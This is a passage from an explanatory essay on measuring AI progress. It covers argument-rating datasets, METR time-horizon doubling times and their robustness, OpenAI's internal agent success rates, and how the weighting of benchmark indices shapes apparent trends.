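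In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR probably used the LMCA dataset, which it lists among its tests of Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues built LMCA on the idea that people can agree on whether an argument is good even when they disagree about its conclusion (*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, 2025).

One item is an argument that is meant to derive a moral "ought" from plain facts. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of her beliefs are true, and it concludes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this objection 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Another critic points out that the "ought" comes in with the second premise, and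 the same raters gave this objection 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4 wrongly accepted the first objection, giving it 0.9 for strength and full marks for correctness.

The dataset has 951 rated critiques of this kind. Cooper and colleagues score a model by checking whether it ranks pairs of critiques in the same order as a human rater. The penalty for a wrong order is larger the further apart the human rated the two critiques. A model would lose about a full point for preferring the bad objection about Aunt Dahlia to the good one, but only 0.1 for mixing up two critiques that the human rated 0.5 and 0.6.

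LMCA can support a trend better than fresh opinions can in one respect, because it compares every model with the same recorded ratings, so standards can't drift between models. But Emery Cooper supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings, and the published ranking of models uses only Cooper's, so a model's score largely measures how well it agrees with one expert. A model that spotted a flaw Cooper had missed would lose marks for it. Cooper rechecked the ratings that differed most from those of the strongest model judges, which should catch some of these cases but could also shift the ratings towards the models' opinions.

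A model could also score well by the shortcut of recognising the style, because long critiques written by the researchers are almost always strong and those written by models are disproportionately weak. The raters didn't see who had written each critique, but it was often obvious when a language model had.

Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR considers its two judgement tasks too few to predict how fast models will improve at such work. METR's Matt Putz, quoted in the article, calls these tasks "much harder to study, and especially to quantify" and expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish. The results do support the narrower claim that in late 2026 leading models were still worse than people at some work that depends on judgement.

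### Rating old and new jokes together

Researchers may still be able to measure a trend in humour. Most of the problems above arise because people judge old outputs at one date and new outputs at another. If the same raters compare old and new jokes in one sitting, without knowing which is which, they apply the same standards to both.

A study of this kind might use five models, released about a year apart from 2022 to 2026. Models with downloadable weights would be the easiest choice, because anyone who has kept a copy can still run the old versions. It could work like this:

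1. Pick 200 news headlines from after the newest model's training ended, and give every model the same headlines with the same instruction.
2. Keep the first joke each model writes, however bad, so that nobody can choose the highlights.
3. Remove formatting and set one length limit for all the jokes.
4. Show raters two jokes about the same headline in random order, and ask which is funnier.
5. Repeat a few pairs later in the session with the order swapped, to measure how consistent each rater is.

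Five models make ten possible pairings, so 200 headlines give 2,000 pairs of jokes. If four people judge each pair, the study needs 8,000 votes, which 80 people can provide by judging 100 pairs each, plus the repeats. Each pairing gets 800 votes, enough for about an 80% chance of detecting that one model wins 55% of the time. Votes from the same rater or about the same headline aren't fully independent, so the real study should be somewhat larger.

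The result would be an Elo-like rating for each year's model, all from one audience and one set of headlines. The ratings could show whether that audience finds newer models funnier, and roughly how much more often they win. Showing that progress had *sped up* would be harder. Suppose each model won 55% of votes against its predecessor in the early years and 60% later on. Those shares correspond to rating gaps of 35 and 70 points. With 800 votes for each comparison, the uncertainty in the difference between two such gaps is about 34 points, so a 35-point difference would be barely detectable.

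Blinding would also be imperfect, since some raters will recognise the habits of older chatbots, much as Cooper and colleagues' raters could often spot a critique by a language model. A style of joke that seemed fresh in 2022 may also have become a cliché because chatbots repeated it so often, and raters would mark it down. The study would measure how funny the old jokes are now, and people may have found them funnier at the time.

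The trend would not cover longer comedy, jokes in conversation or the tastes of other audiences. To extend it a year later, the researchers would have to recruit new raters and show them some of the old jokes alongside the new ones. If the old jokes kept roughly the same ratings relative to one another, the researchers could reasonably join the two sets of results.

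## Comparing rates of improvement across tasks

A study like that could show how quickly AI jokes are getting funnier for one audience, but not whether they are improving faster than AI-written code. That comparison requires a unit that applies to both tasks, and nobody knows how many points of funniness equal a given gain on a coding test.

Percentage points might seem to be a common unit for comparing rates of improvement, since most benchmarks use them. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, October 2025) compared the leading scores on GPQA Diamond and two harder benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, with those from around the start of the year. Humanity's Last Exam has very hard questions by experts from over 100 fields, and FrontierMath has maths problems that take experts hours or days.

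| Benchmark | Start of 2025 | October 2025 | Points gained | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5% | 25% | 20 | 21% |
| FrontierMath | 10% | 25% | 15 | 17% |
| GPQA Diamond | 75% | 85% | 10 | 40% |

Models gained the fewest points on GPQA Diamond but eliminated the largest share of their errors there. The number of points gained also depends on which questions the designers included. If half the questions in Humanity's Last Exam had been ones every model could already answer, the same progress would have raised the score by 10 points instead of 20.

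### Human working time as a unit

METR's time horizon measures tasks by how long they take skilled people. Second Thoughts explains that this unit is attractive because it puts easy and hard sets of tasks on the same scale, while nobody has built a single benchmark that is easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) starts by measuring how long tasks take people. Its 170 tasks range from spotting which of four files is a shell script (three seconds) to fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation (nine minutes) and making a trading program run 30 times faster (eight hours). Professionals with about five years' experience made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For example, if one person takes 30 minutes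 and another takes two hours, the length is one hour, which is twice the shorter time and half the longer one.

AI models then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers converted each result into a success or a failure. For each model, they fitted a curve that relates the chance of success $p$ to the logarithm of the task's length $t$. Written without logarithms, it is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

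The number $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the formula gives a 50% chance of success, so $h$ is the model's time horizon.

Suppose a model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its odds of success fall from 4 to 1 down to 1 to 4, a factor of 16, while the tasks become 16 times longer. So $\beta$ is 1, and each doubling of length halves the odds:

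| Task length | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 1 hour | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This model has a time horizon of one hour. If a model released eight months later completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks, its horizon is four hours. The horizon has doubled twice in eight months, so the doubling time is four months.

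Kwa and colleagues found a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for o3 (April 2025). In their best fit, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days. They also calculated the task length at which each model succeeds 80% of the time. These horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

Doubling times are easier to compare than horizons. If METR had timed people who work twice as fast, every task, and so every horizon, would be half as long, but the doubling time would stay the same. This matters because people's speeds vary widely. When METR had contractors fix some issues in its own software, they took five to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers.

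### Doubling times in different domains

In July 2025 METR extended the method to benchmarks from other domains, relying on existing or estimated task times. Across nine benchmarks, the median doubling time was about four months, but individual benchmarks ranged from 2.5 to 17 months. Tesla's self-driving software was among the slowest to improve. These differences compound quickly:

| Doubling time | Growth over two years | A one-hour horizon becomes |
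|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | $2^{24/2.5} \approx 776$ times | 776 hours, more than four months of work |
| 4 months | $2^{24/4} = 64$ times | 64 hours, or eight working days |
| 17 months | $2^{24/17} \approx 2.7$ times | 2 hours 40 minutes |

Time horizons don't work well as a unit when longer tasks aren't harder. METR found this with Video-MME, a set of questions about videos, where models did nearly as well on long videos as on short ones. A person may need an hour to watch a film, but the answer to a question about it may be in a single scene. The fitted curve is then almost flat, so a small change in success rate changes the horizon a lot. Raising the success rate at the current horizon from 50% to 55% multiplies the horizon by 1.2 if the slope $\beta$ is 1, but by more than seven if $\beta$ is 0.1.

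Mistakes in the task times can also distort the doubling time if they affect short and long tasks differently. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software fixes, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days, against 143 days for 2024's models on their own tasks. They suspect that the SWE-bench time estimates, which are for engineers who know the code well, are especially low for the easy fixes. Suppose an easy fix listed at 7.5 minutes would take a contractor 30 minutes, while a hard fix listed at two hours would take two hours. If the time horizon grows from the easy fix to the hard one, it doubles four times by the listed times but only twice by the contractor's times.

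Even if we knew exactly how long each task takes people, some doublings of the time horizon would be easier than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They used which models solved each task to estimate how hard it was for AI, then compared this with how long people took. Difficulty barely rose with task length between two and 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

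This complicates comparisons between domains. If difficulty followed the same pattern in other domains, models would seem to improve unusually fast in any domain where they were passing through the easy stretch. Steady doubling also may or may not mean that capability itself is growing exponentially.

### How reliable the trend is

Kinniment and colleagues updated the trend in November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks. On METR's largely software tasks, the time horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models have horizons of up to 27 hours. At that rate, horizons would grow about 100-fold in two years, compared with about 12-fold at the 207-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found.

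The horizons of individual models are much less certain than the trend. Lee gives an interval of five to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. One reason is that few long tasks have measured times. METR (2026) had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January version, and used estimates for the rest.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much METR's results depend on its human timings. METR treats each task's length as exact, though it may come from only a few attempts. ErnestScribbler accounted for that uncertainty and included failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages. Including the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%, since a task that some people fail probably takes longer than the successful times suggest. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower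 horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

To see why, suppose that the recorded length of a task is $c\,t^k$ when the correct length is $t$. The recorded horizon is then $c\,h^k$, and its logarithm is

$$\log_2(c\,h^k) = \log_2 c + k\log_2 h$$

The constant $c$ moves the whole trend line up or down. Only $k$ changes its slope, by making the error grow or shrink with the length of the task.

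METR may have introduced an error of this type by giving harder tasks to stronger engineers, which would make the recorded times for long tasks too short. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this. If $k$ were 0.8, a recorded doubling time of 3.6 months would correspond to 2.9 months for people of constant skill. Overestimating the lengths of the longest tasks would have the opposite effect.

The same distinction helps answer Witkin's objections in *Against the METR graph*. Witkin points out that METR had only about three successful timings per task, mostly from people in its employees' professional network, and that it paid the people it timed by the hour, which rewards working slowly. METR also paid bonuses for speed, and even if everyone had worked at half speed, the doubling time would be the same.

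Witkin's point about leaked answers matters more for the trend. About a third of the task families Witkin could check had public solutions, so models may have seen some of them in training. If newer models remember more of these solutions than older ones did, the measured horizon would grow faster than the models' actual ability.

Witkin also argues that the tasks are too tidy. They are scored automatically, set few limits on resources and rarely punish a single mistake heavily. No model in the 2025 study completed more than 30% of the messier half. Kwa and colleagues also found that models did worse on messier tasks, but success on the messier half was rising at a similar rate to success on the tidier half. This suggests that performance on messy tasks lags by a fairly constant amount, at least up to early 2025.

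### Success on OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI has published data on a less tidy set of tasks: the work its researchers hand to coding agents, which are models that can write and run code by themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) groups these tasks by how long a person would probably need:

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
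|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The figures count tasks that the agents completed without human help. Such help was common a few months earlier. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months.

Even setting the formula aside, these numbers look much lower than METR's. A model with a 27-hour horizon on METR's tasks should complete well over half of two-to-four-hour tasks, but OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half.

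Success also varied widely by type of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives several of the rates:

| Type of work | Success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing software that runs finished models | 25% |

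The 35% figure comes from Infobae (2026), a Spanish-language news site. These figures are success rates at one point in time rather than rates of improvement, and one type of work may involve longer tasks than another. For example, checking a training run for errors may involve much less work than writing the software that serves a model to millions of users.

The trend from March to October isn't a clean measurement of improvement either, because nobody held the tasks fixed. Infobae reports that OpenAI warned that part of the gain may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate. OpenAI's earlier report used an AI agent to classify whether each task had succeeded and left out uncertain cases, so the agent's errors could also affect the rates.

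### Naam's argument that the gap is growing

The writer Ramez Naam argues that forecasts should be based on data like OpenAI's instead of benchmarks. *The Real World vs the Graphs* (Naam, 2026) estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

Naam compares these figures with projections of METR's 80% horizon. The projections use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks, and a rule of thumb that a five-point increase corresponds to one doubling of the horizon. The projected horizons are 33 times as long as the horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google.

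Even a large gap would only delay a forecast if it stayed constant. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so the delay would be about 18 months at METR's latest pace. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If that continued, the delay would keep getting longer.

Part of the gap probably exists because the two sources base task length on different people. METR times skilled people who are new to the task. If OpenAI's estimates reflect researchers who already know the company's code, the same job will count as a much shorter task. Naam accepts that this could explain up to a tenfold difference.

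Familiarity could explain most of the gap if we use METR's measured horizons instead of projections. If 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, METR's 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to roughly 4.5 to 7 hours at 80% success, which is 17 to 25 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. The contractors who fixed METR's software took five to 18 times as long as its maintainers, so familiarity might explain almost all of a gap that size, or leave as much as a factor of five unexplained.

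The best reply to the claim that the gap is *widening* is that it depends heavily on the success rate. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's four figures, with the midpoint of each time range on a logarithmic scale, gives these rough horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not far from METR's 3.6 months, but the 80% horizon hardly changed. The fitted curve became flatter as agents improved a great deal at long tasks, which they had usually failed, while their reliability on short tasks changed little.

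The 80% figures are also fragile, because both lie far below the two-to-eight-hour range of the data. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 34% or 36% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 20 or 13 minutes, respectively. Naam used more of OpenAI's data, but a few months is a short period for establishing a trend. The Google data cover only one period, so they can't show whether the gap is growing there.

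Researchers may also have started giving agents harder work. OpenAI's September report found that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this effect, since a vague three-hour request can be much harder than a precise request of the same length. But the bias could be in the opposite direction if researchers learned to avoid requests that agents tend to get wrong.

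Naam gives strong evidence that AI performance on real research work lags well behind benchmarks, and forecasts of AI research automation should account for it. The evidence that the lag is growing is weaker, but even at 50% success, a doubling time of five months against METR's 3.6 would nearly double the gap each year. OpenAI could test directly whether the lag is growing by having its latest agents redo a random sample of the requests that researchers made in March.

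### Why some tasks improve faster

Toner's explanation for jaggedness may also explain uneven progress. Developers can train models intensively on tasks where a program can check the answers. Such training is difficult for work like choosing a new research direction, according to Newsroom America, because success is hard to define and slow to confirm.

Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and maths, which fits this explanation. The only measure that showed no acceleration, WeirdML V2, also fits, because it tests models on unusual machine-learning problems under conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

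Bengio and colleagues also report that the gains from reasoning models were most striking on tasks where answers are easy to verify, but gains are also easiest to see on those tasks. If models had improved just as much at business strategy, there would be no comparable chart to show it.

Checkable rewards can't explain all of the progress, because horizons were already growing quickly before reasoning models existed. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds in 2019, and Nguyen and Fithian put GPT-4's at four minutes in 2023, which means the horizon doubled about every seven months. Between GPT-4 and o3, the doubling time fell to about five months. Training models to reason may have sped up a trend that was already being driven by more data, larger models and better training methods.

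It is hard to tell how much of the progress in programming and maths comes from how easily answers can be checked and how much from developers' priorities, since Epoch AI notes that AI companies deliberately targeted both subjects. Checkable results make fast improvement possible, but developers still have to train models on them. For example, a program can check the result of a chess game perfectly, yet GPT-5.5 played much worse than GPT-5.4, probably because OpenAI was concentrating on other skills.

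Training data clearly affects what a model can do, as the chess games in OpenAI's training text suggest, but how much it explains differences in the rate of improvement is less clear. The web has a lot of public code, often with tests and discussions of errors, but few records of how a manager settles a dispute or a scientist abandons a project. Companies can buy or create such records, and models might then improve suddenly in a field after years of slow progress.

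The speed of feedback could also affect how quickly AI improves at a task. A coding test may take seconds, whereas a business strategy may take years to succeed or fail. There is little evidence about how much this matters on its own, because tasks with quick feedback usually have clear answers as well. Building a large AI model would be a useful exception, because its performance is fairly easy to score but a full training run takes weeks or months.

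OpenAI's results by type of work don't fully fit any of these explanations. Software for running models is relatively easy to test, but agents succeeded at those tasks only 25% of the time. They did much better at communication, which has no automatic test. Perhaps the communication tasks were simpler, or people were more forgiving of an adequate message than of software that crashed.

### Whether gains spread to other tasks

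If training on maths and code also makes models better at other work, trends on verifiable tasks can support much broader forecasts. There is some reason to expect this. Kwa and colleagues read samples of failed attempts and found that in 12 of 31, GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that didn't work. The newer reasoning model o1 did so in only two of 32, even though it was failing at harder tasks. Noticing that an approach isn't working and trying another should help with almost any long task, such as planning an event or writing a report.

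The trend was similar on METR's messier tasks, which shows that progress extended to less orderly software work. The comparison can't show whether progress also extended to work that people have to judge, because every task in it was scored automatically.

METR's evaluation-design task does require such judgement, and newer models have improved at it. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks and said that understanding them would take much more work.

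OpenAI's researchers have also described a small change in who comes up with ideas. According to Infobae, those who worked on pretraining, the initial stage of learning from text, credited people with all the main ideas for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, they said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights, and another said an idea started to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

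This could be an early sign that gains in coding are spreading to research judgement. But the evidence comes from a few people's accounts, and researchers on other teams still said that people had come up with every idea they named. Some also said that agents lacked research taste and produced poor work that needed close checking.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of training on verifiable tasks, because new models also differ in size, data and other training. A better test would take two copies of one model and train only one further on maths and code. People could then compare the two copies' summaries, research plans and jokes without knowing which copy wrote which. If they preferred the further-trained copy's work more often, that would be direct evidence that the gains had spread beyond maths and code, and the results for each task would show how far.

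## Averaging many tasks: the choice of tasks and weights

Most published measures of overall AI progress combine scores from many tasks into a single number, called an *aggregate index*, and track it over time. When tasks improve at different rates, the method of combining their scores can determine whether progress appears to speed up or slow down.

Suppose the best available model scores 10, 20 and 40 out of 100 on task A at three dates a year apart, and 40, 70 and 80 on task B. Here are four ways to average the two tasks:

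| Average | First date | Second date | Third date | First gain | Second gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 25 | 45 | 60 | 20 | 15 |
| 80% weight on A | 16 | 30 | 48 | 14 | 18 |
| 80% weight on B | 34 | 60 | 72 | 26 | 12 |
| Geometric mean | 20 | 37.4 | 56.6 | 17.4 | 19.2 |

Progress slowed under the plain mean, slowed sharply with most of the weight on B, and sped up with most of the weight on A. If A has a weight of $w$, the first gain is $30 - 20w$ and the second is $10 + 10w$, so the second is larger only when A has more than two-thirds of the weight.

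The geometric mean, $\sqrt{A \times B}$, treats the two tasks equally but still shows a speed-up in points. A doubled in both years, and each doubling multiplies the geometric mean by about 1.4, which adds more points when the mean is already higher. In percentage terms, though, even this average's growth slowed, from 87% to 51%.

### Baskets and links

Economists have the same problem when they measure inflation, because rents may rise while television prices fall. Statisticians choose a *basket* of goods and services and weight each item by its share of household spending, so rent counts for much more than televisions. The result doesn't fit every household, but the weights at least come from a record of what people buy.

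AI has no equivalent record of how much each task matters. Data on what people use AI for come closest, but as Morris and colleagues pointed out, people stop asking for things that models do badly.

Baskets also go out of date. When statisticians replace one, they price the old and new baskets in the same month and use that month to join the two series, a method called *chain-linking*. Suppose the old basket takes the index from 100 to 104. The new basket costs £250 in the month of the switch and £255 a year later, so the linked index becomes

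$$104 \times \frac{255}{250} = 106.1$$

Without the link, the change of basket would look like a huge jump in prices.

### A basket that keeps changing

The evaluation company Artificial Analysis changes its basket of AI tests often. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average, and Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 in October with these tests:

| Category | Test | Weight | Leading model |
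|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase: long office projects | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| | AutomationBench-AA: workflows in business software | 5% | Gemini 4 Argon |
| | GDP.pdf: questions about long documents | 5% | Muse Wonder Full |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0: changes to real software projects | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0: work through a command line | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
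| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science: research workflows | 15% | GPT-6 Astra |
| | CritPt v2: research-level physics | 10% | GPT-6 Astra |
| General | AA-Omniscience: knowledge and avoiding false answers | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| | HLE-Diamond: expert questions | 10% | Claude Opus 5.5 |

Each category counts for a quarter of the total, so the index treats coding and science as equally important. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes the index as primarily text-based and in English. Speech and most other languages therefore have almost no weight, although the company tests them separately.

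Claude Opus 5.5 leads the index with 58 points, one ahead of GPT-6 Astra. But Astra is about seven points ahead on the science tests. Raising science from 25% of the index to roughly 35%, and shrinking the other categories in proportion, would tie the two models.

How much a test matters depends on both its official weight and how widely the models' scores on it vary. If two models differ by 20 points on one test and by two on another, and the tests have equal weights, the first contributes ten times as much to the gap between the models' averages. AA-Briefcase produces Elo-style ratings, such as 1,812 for its leader, which need converting before they can be averaged with percentages. A conversion that spread the models twice as far apart would double the test's influence, even if its official weight stayed at 15%.

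The choice of questions within a test matters too, as Humanity's Last Exam showed. Seven leading models had answered 30 of CritPt v2's 70 questions correctly in all five attempts. Artificial Analysis dropped those 30, so the same improvement in physics looks 1.75 times as large as it would on the full test.

Replacing whole tests can make progress look like decline. In January 2026 the Artificial Analysis index swapped three older tests for harder ones, and the top score fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a three-way tie*. The blogger datamager noticed that the top score was 69 in August 2025 and 61 a year later, even though the models had clearly improved. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 in August 2026 and 51 after two more updates to the index in September.

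Updates don't lower every model's score by the same amount, so they also change the gaps between models. An early assessment reproduced in OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* found that GPT-6 Astra performed about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the Intelligence Index. Astra led by four points on version 4.2, which Artificial Analysis released on 4 September, and by six points on version 4.3 five days later.

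Changes to the basket explain much of this. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Astra was about 45 rating points below Sol on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work. GDPval-AA had the largest weight in the index in June, at 20%, but only 10% by September. AA-Briefcase, where Astra was about 90 points ahead, had joined the index with a weight of 15%. Version 4.3 then added Terminal-Bench 4.0 with a weight of 10%. Astra led Sol by 19 points on that test, which alone contributed almost two points to its overall lead.

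Version 5 dropped GDPval-AA. The updates were reasonable because several old tests had saturated and private tests make it harder for developers to train on the answers. But a forecaster who read the new scores as a continuation of the old ones would be measuring changes in the tests as well as in the models.

The choice of tests also affects the answers to policy questions, such as how far open models, whose weights can be downloaded, lag behind closed ones. On version 4.3, the best open model was three points behind the leader. On version 5, the gap was 12 points, counting Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open model although its developer had not yet released the weights. The two new tests, FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, account for more than six of those 12 points. Yet Kimi K3.1 Pro has the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

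Chain-linking works less well for AI models than for prices, because the result depends on which model is used as the link. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 53 on version 4.3 to 57 on version 5, whereas the score of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open model, fell from at least 42 to 32. Claude Opus 5.5's 58 on version 5 is therefore equivalent to 54 on version 4.3 if Astra is the link, but to at least 76 if GLM-5.3 is. A link based on many models would be steadier, but it would still depend on which models the index makers chose.

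In June, Artificial Analysis described its Intelligence Index as a way to track AI progress as well as compare models, but it now publishes a separate Progress Index for comparisons over time. According to the company, the Progress Index uses item response theory, which estimates together how hard each test is and how capable each model is. With this method, a harder test lowers models' raw scores without automatically lowering their estimated ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the similar approach behind Epoch AI's Capabilities Index.

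### Ten domains with equal weight

An index can also start from a theory of intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It uses ten domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. Each domain is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 counts as AGI.

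| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total score more than doubled in about two years. But in the three memory domains together, it rose only from 20% of the available points to 27%, while in the other seven it rose from 30% to 70%. Progress toward AGI therefore looks much slower to someone who thinks memory is the main obstacle than to someone who thinks it is a detail.

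One clear advantage of the ten domains is that psychological theory fixed them in advance, so nobody can quietly drop one after a model does badly in it (*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, 2026). But the theory doesn't supply the weights. Psychologists found that people's abilities fall into these groups, which doesn't imply that the groups are equally important in a machine.

The parts within each domain are also weighted equally, with odd results. Speed has ten parts worth one point each, and one of them is a test of handling a mouse, for instance by drawing as many circles as possible in 20 seconds. That test counts half as much as all of history, which is worth two points.

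Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system could earn nine points for speed while being unable to store memories. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They chose equal weights to emphasise breadth and say other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that a model with a total of 90% but no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

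### Weighting by economic importance

Benchmark designers can choose tasks by their economic value without deciding what intelligence is. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) draws its tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product (GDP). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. *GDPval*'s finding that leading models were improving roughly linearly is therefore about paid knowledge work, as the people who do it today would judge it.

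GDP determines which occupations get into the benchmark, but it may have little effect on how much each one counts. OpenAI reports 1,320 tasks, an average of 30 per occupation. If the tasks are spread evenly and the score is a plain average, an occupation with a small wage bill counts as much as one with a wage bill ten times the size. A forecaster could correct this by weighting each occupation's score by its total wages.

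Wages are still an imperfect guide to a task's importance. They measure what employers pay for the task now, which may fall once AI can do it cheaply. They also leave out unpaid work, such as caring for a relative, and understate the value of work that mostly benefits people other than the employer, such as basic research.

### Tasks with no weight at all

Leaving a task out of an average is the same as giving it a weight of zero. For example, none of the nine tests in the Intelligence Index requires a model to write a joke, humour isn't among the abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues list, and GDP includes jokes only when someone pays for them. These indices would therefore stay the same if every model lost its ability to be funny.

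Index makers understandably leave out tasks that have no agreed score. But if checkable tasks improve faster than these, as Toner's argument suggests, an average of only checkable tasks will overstate progress on the full range of work.

Suppose we add jokes as a third task to the two-task example, and a panel scores them 30, 31 and 32 at the three dates. The plain mean now gains about 14 points and then 10, instead of 20 and then 15, so including a task that barely improved reduces the measured progress by almost a third.

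### When the weakest step sets the pace

A weighted average lets a strong score make up for a weak one. Many jobs don't work like that. If a job has ten steps and a model does each one correctly 95% of the time, the chance that it gets all ten right is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

Suppose a model does each of nine steps in a ten-step job correctly 99% of the time, and the tenth only 50% of the time. Its average reliability across the steps is still about 94%, but it completes the whole job only 46% of the time. Making the other nine steps perfect would raise that to just 50%, and any further improvement would have to come from the tenth step.

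This calculation assumes that errors are independent and never corrected. If the model corrected four out of five of its mistakes, each 95% step would become 99% reliable, and the ten-step job would succeed about 90% of the time. A modest gain in checking its own work could therefore raise the job's success rate more than large gains at most of the individual steps.

Real tests show the same gap between doing most of a job and finishing it. In AutomationBench-AA, models carry out business workflows with several objectives. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra averaged 68.5% when it received credit for each objective it met, but it met every objective without breaking any rules in only 41.6% of workflows.

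The Intelligence Index uses the more generous of these two scores. For GDP.pdf, however, it gives a model credit for a task only if the answer meets every criterion. Each task has about 13 criteria, and Astra passed 33% of the tasks. If the criteria were independent, a model could reach that score by meeting about 92% of them. The index therefore mixes partial credit with all-or-nothing scoring, and the same improvement will look quite different depending on the test.

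Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applies the same idea to the ten domains. The proposal uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent $p$:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

When $p$ is 1, this is the plain mean. As $p$ falls, low scores pull the result down more. It becomes the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0 and the harmonic mean at −1, and it approaches the single lowest score as $p$ heads towards minus infinity. Fourati's overall measure is the average of $M_p$ for all values of $p$ between −1 and 1. The calculation uses an earlier set of scores, in which GPT-5's total was 58:

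| Model | Plain mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Overall measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

GPT-5 was much further from human level on the overall measure than on the plain mean. But its progress since GPT-4 looks faster on the overall measure, which more than tripled while the plain mean roughly doubled.

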